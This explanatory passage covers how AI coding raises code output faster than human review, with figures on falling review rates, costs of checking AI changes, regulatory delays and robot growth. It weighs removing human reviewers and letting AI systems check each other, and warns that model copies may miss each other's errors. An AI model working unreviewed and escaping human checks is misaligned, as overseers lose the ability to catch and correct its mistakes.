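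*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one company for 28 months, from before most of them used AI until it wrote most of their code. The number of pull requests (proposed changes to shared code) they made rose to 2.09 times the earlier level. The load on each reviewer also doubled, and the share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent. On these figures, people reviewed about 1.6 times as many changes as before, while the number that no person reviewed grew sixfold.

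More code does not bring a proportional increase in finished software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026) that AI tools raised coding activity by as much as 180 per cent but releases by only 30 per cent. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI-written code and human review, which makes each a poor replacement for the other. In the formula above, this is a ρ of −3. If code and review mattered equally at the start, unlimited code with no extra review would raise output by only 26 per cent.

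The effect of these tools is growing, however. Agents that manage files and prepare whole pull requests had about twice as much effect on released software as earlier tools that completed lines of code. The agents do more of the steps between writing code and releasing it, so less of the gain is lost in those steps.

### Human review

Suppose a million copies of an AI system each propose one change a day, and each change takes a person an hour to check. Checking everything would take 125,000 reviewers working eight hours a day. Checking one change in 20 would take 6,250 reviewers and leave the other 95 per cent unchecked.

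Some organisations already accept less review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public software projects from 224 organisations that work on AI. A person other than the author reviewed about 80 per cent of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI use. The rate was below 30 per cent for people who ran fleets of agents. It was already only about 50 per cent for the same people in early 2024, before such agents were in use, so AI explains only part of the difference. The gap in review rates between ordinary AI-written changes and other changes also disappears after adjusting for how much each contributor submits.

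One reply is that slow people won't hold back fast AI for long, because companies will remove them from the steps they slow down. A company that waits for human approval risks losing to one that doesn't. AI systems could instead review each other's work as fast as they write it.

But removing the reviewer saves time only if the work was good enough without review. Mistakes that reach customers or enter a training run can waste more time than the check would have taken, and copies of the same model may miss each other's errors. Chan and colleagues add that people who take less part in AI research could lose the expertise they need to find problems. Companies can remove most human checks whenever they like, but without reliable automatic checks, their output may grow much less than the number of changes they make.

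### Institutions and robots

Benjamin Jones's *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* models how much AI could speed up progress in any field, from cancer treatment to software design. The gain depends on the share of research tasks that AI does, how productive it is at them and how much the remaining tasks limit overall progress. Software development has few physical steps, so results from AI companies probably overstate what the same number of AI workers would add in other fields.

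Laws and official procedures limit how fast some of those remaining tasks can be done. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives the example of the first American COVID-19 vaccine, where the committee that advised on emergency approval met almost a month after the company announced its trial results. One possible reason is that the regulator must announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead. If technology advanced ten times as fast but people did not speed up, it would be as if everyone were awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day.

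People can change a notice period far more easily than the time a drug takes to work, and governments do shorten procedures in emergencies. An institution that loses enough by waiting may also hand the decision to an AI system. How soon this happens depends on politics and trust in the systems, so it could differ greatly between countries and industries.

Physical work is harder to speed up because AI systems need robots or other machines to do it. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 4.7 million industrial robots in factories in 2024, or one for every 750 workers worldwide. Most repeat a narrow set of movements and could not replace a plumber or a nurse. If the number of robots grew by 10 per cent a year, it would take about 70 years to match today's number of workers.

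AI could shorten this by designing better robots and running the factories that make them. Building robots also avoids much of the parallelisation penalty, because a second factory doubles the supply, as Trammell points out. If the number of robots doubled every year, it would match the human workforce in nine and a half years. But after three years there would be only 38 million robots, about one for every 90 workers, and AI systems would still depend on people for most physical tasks.
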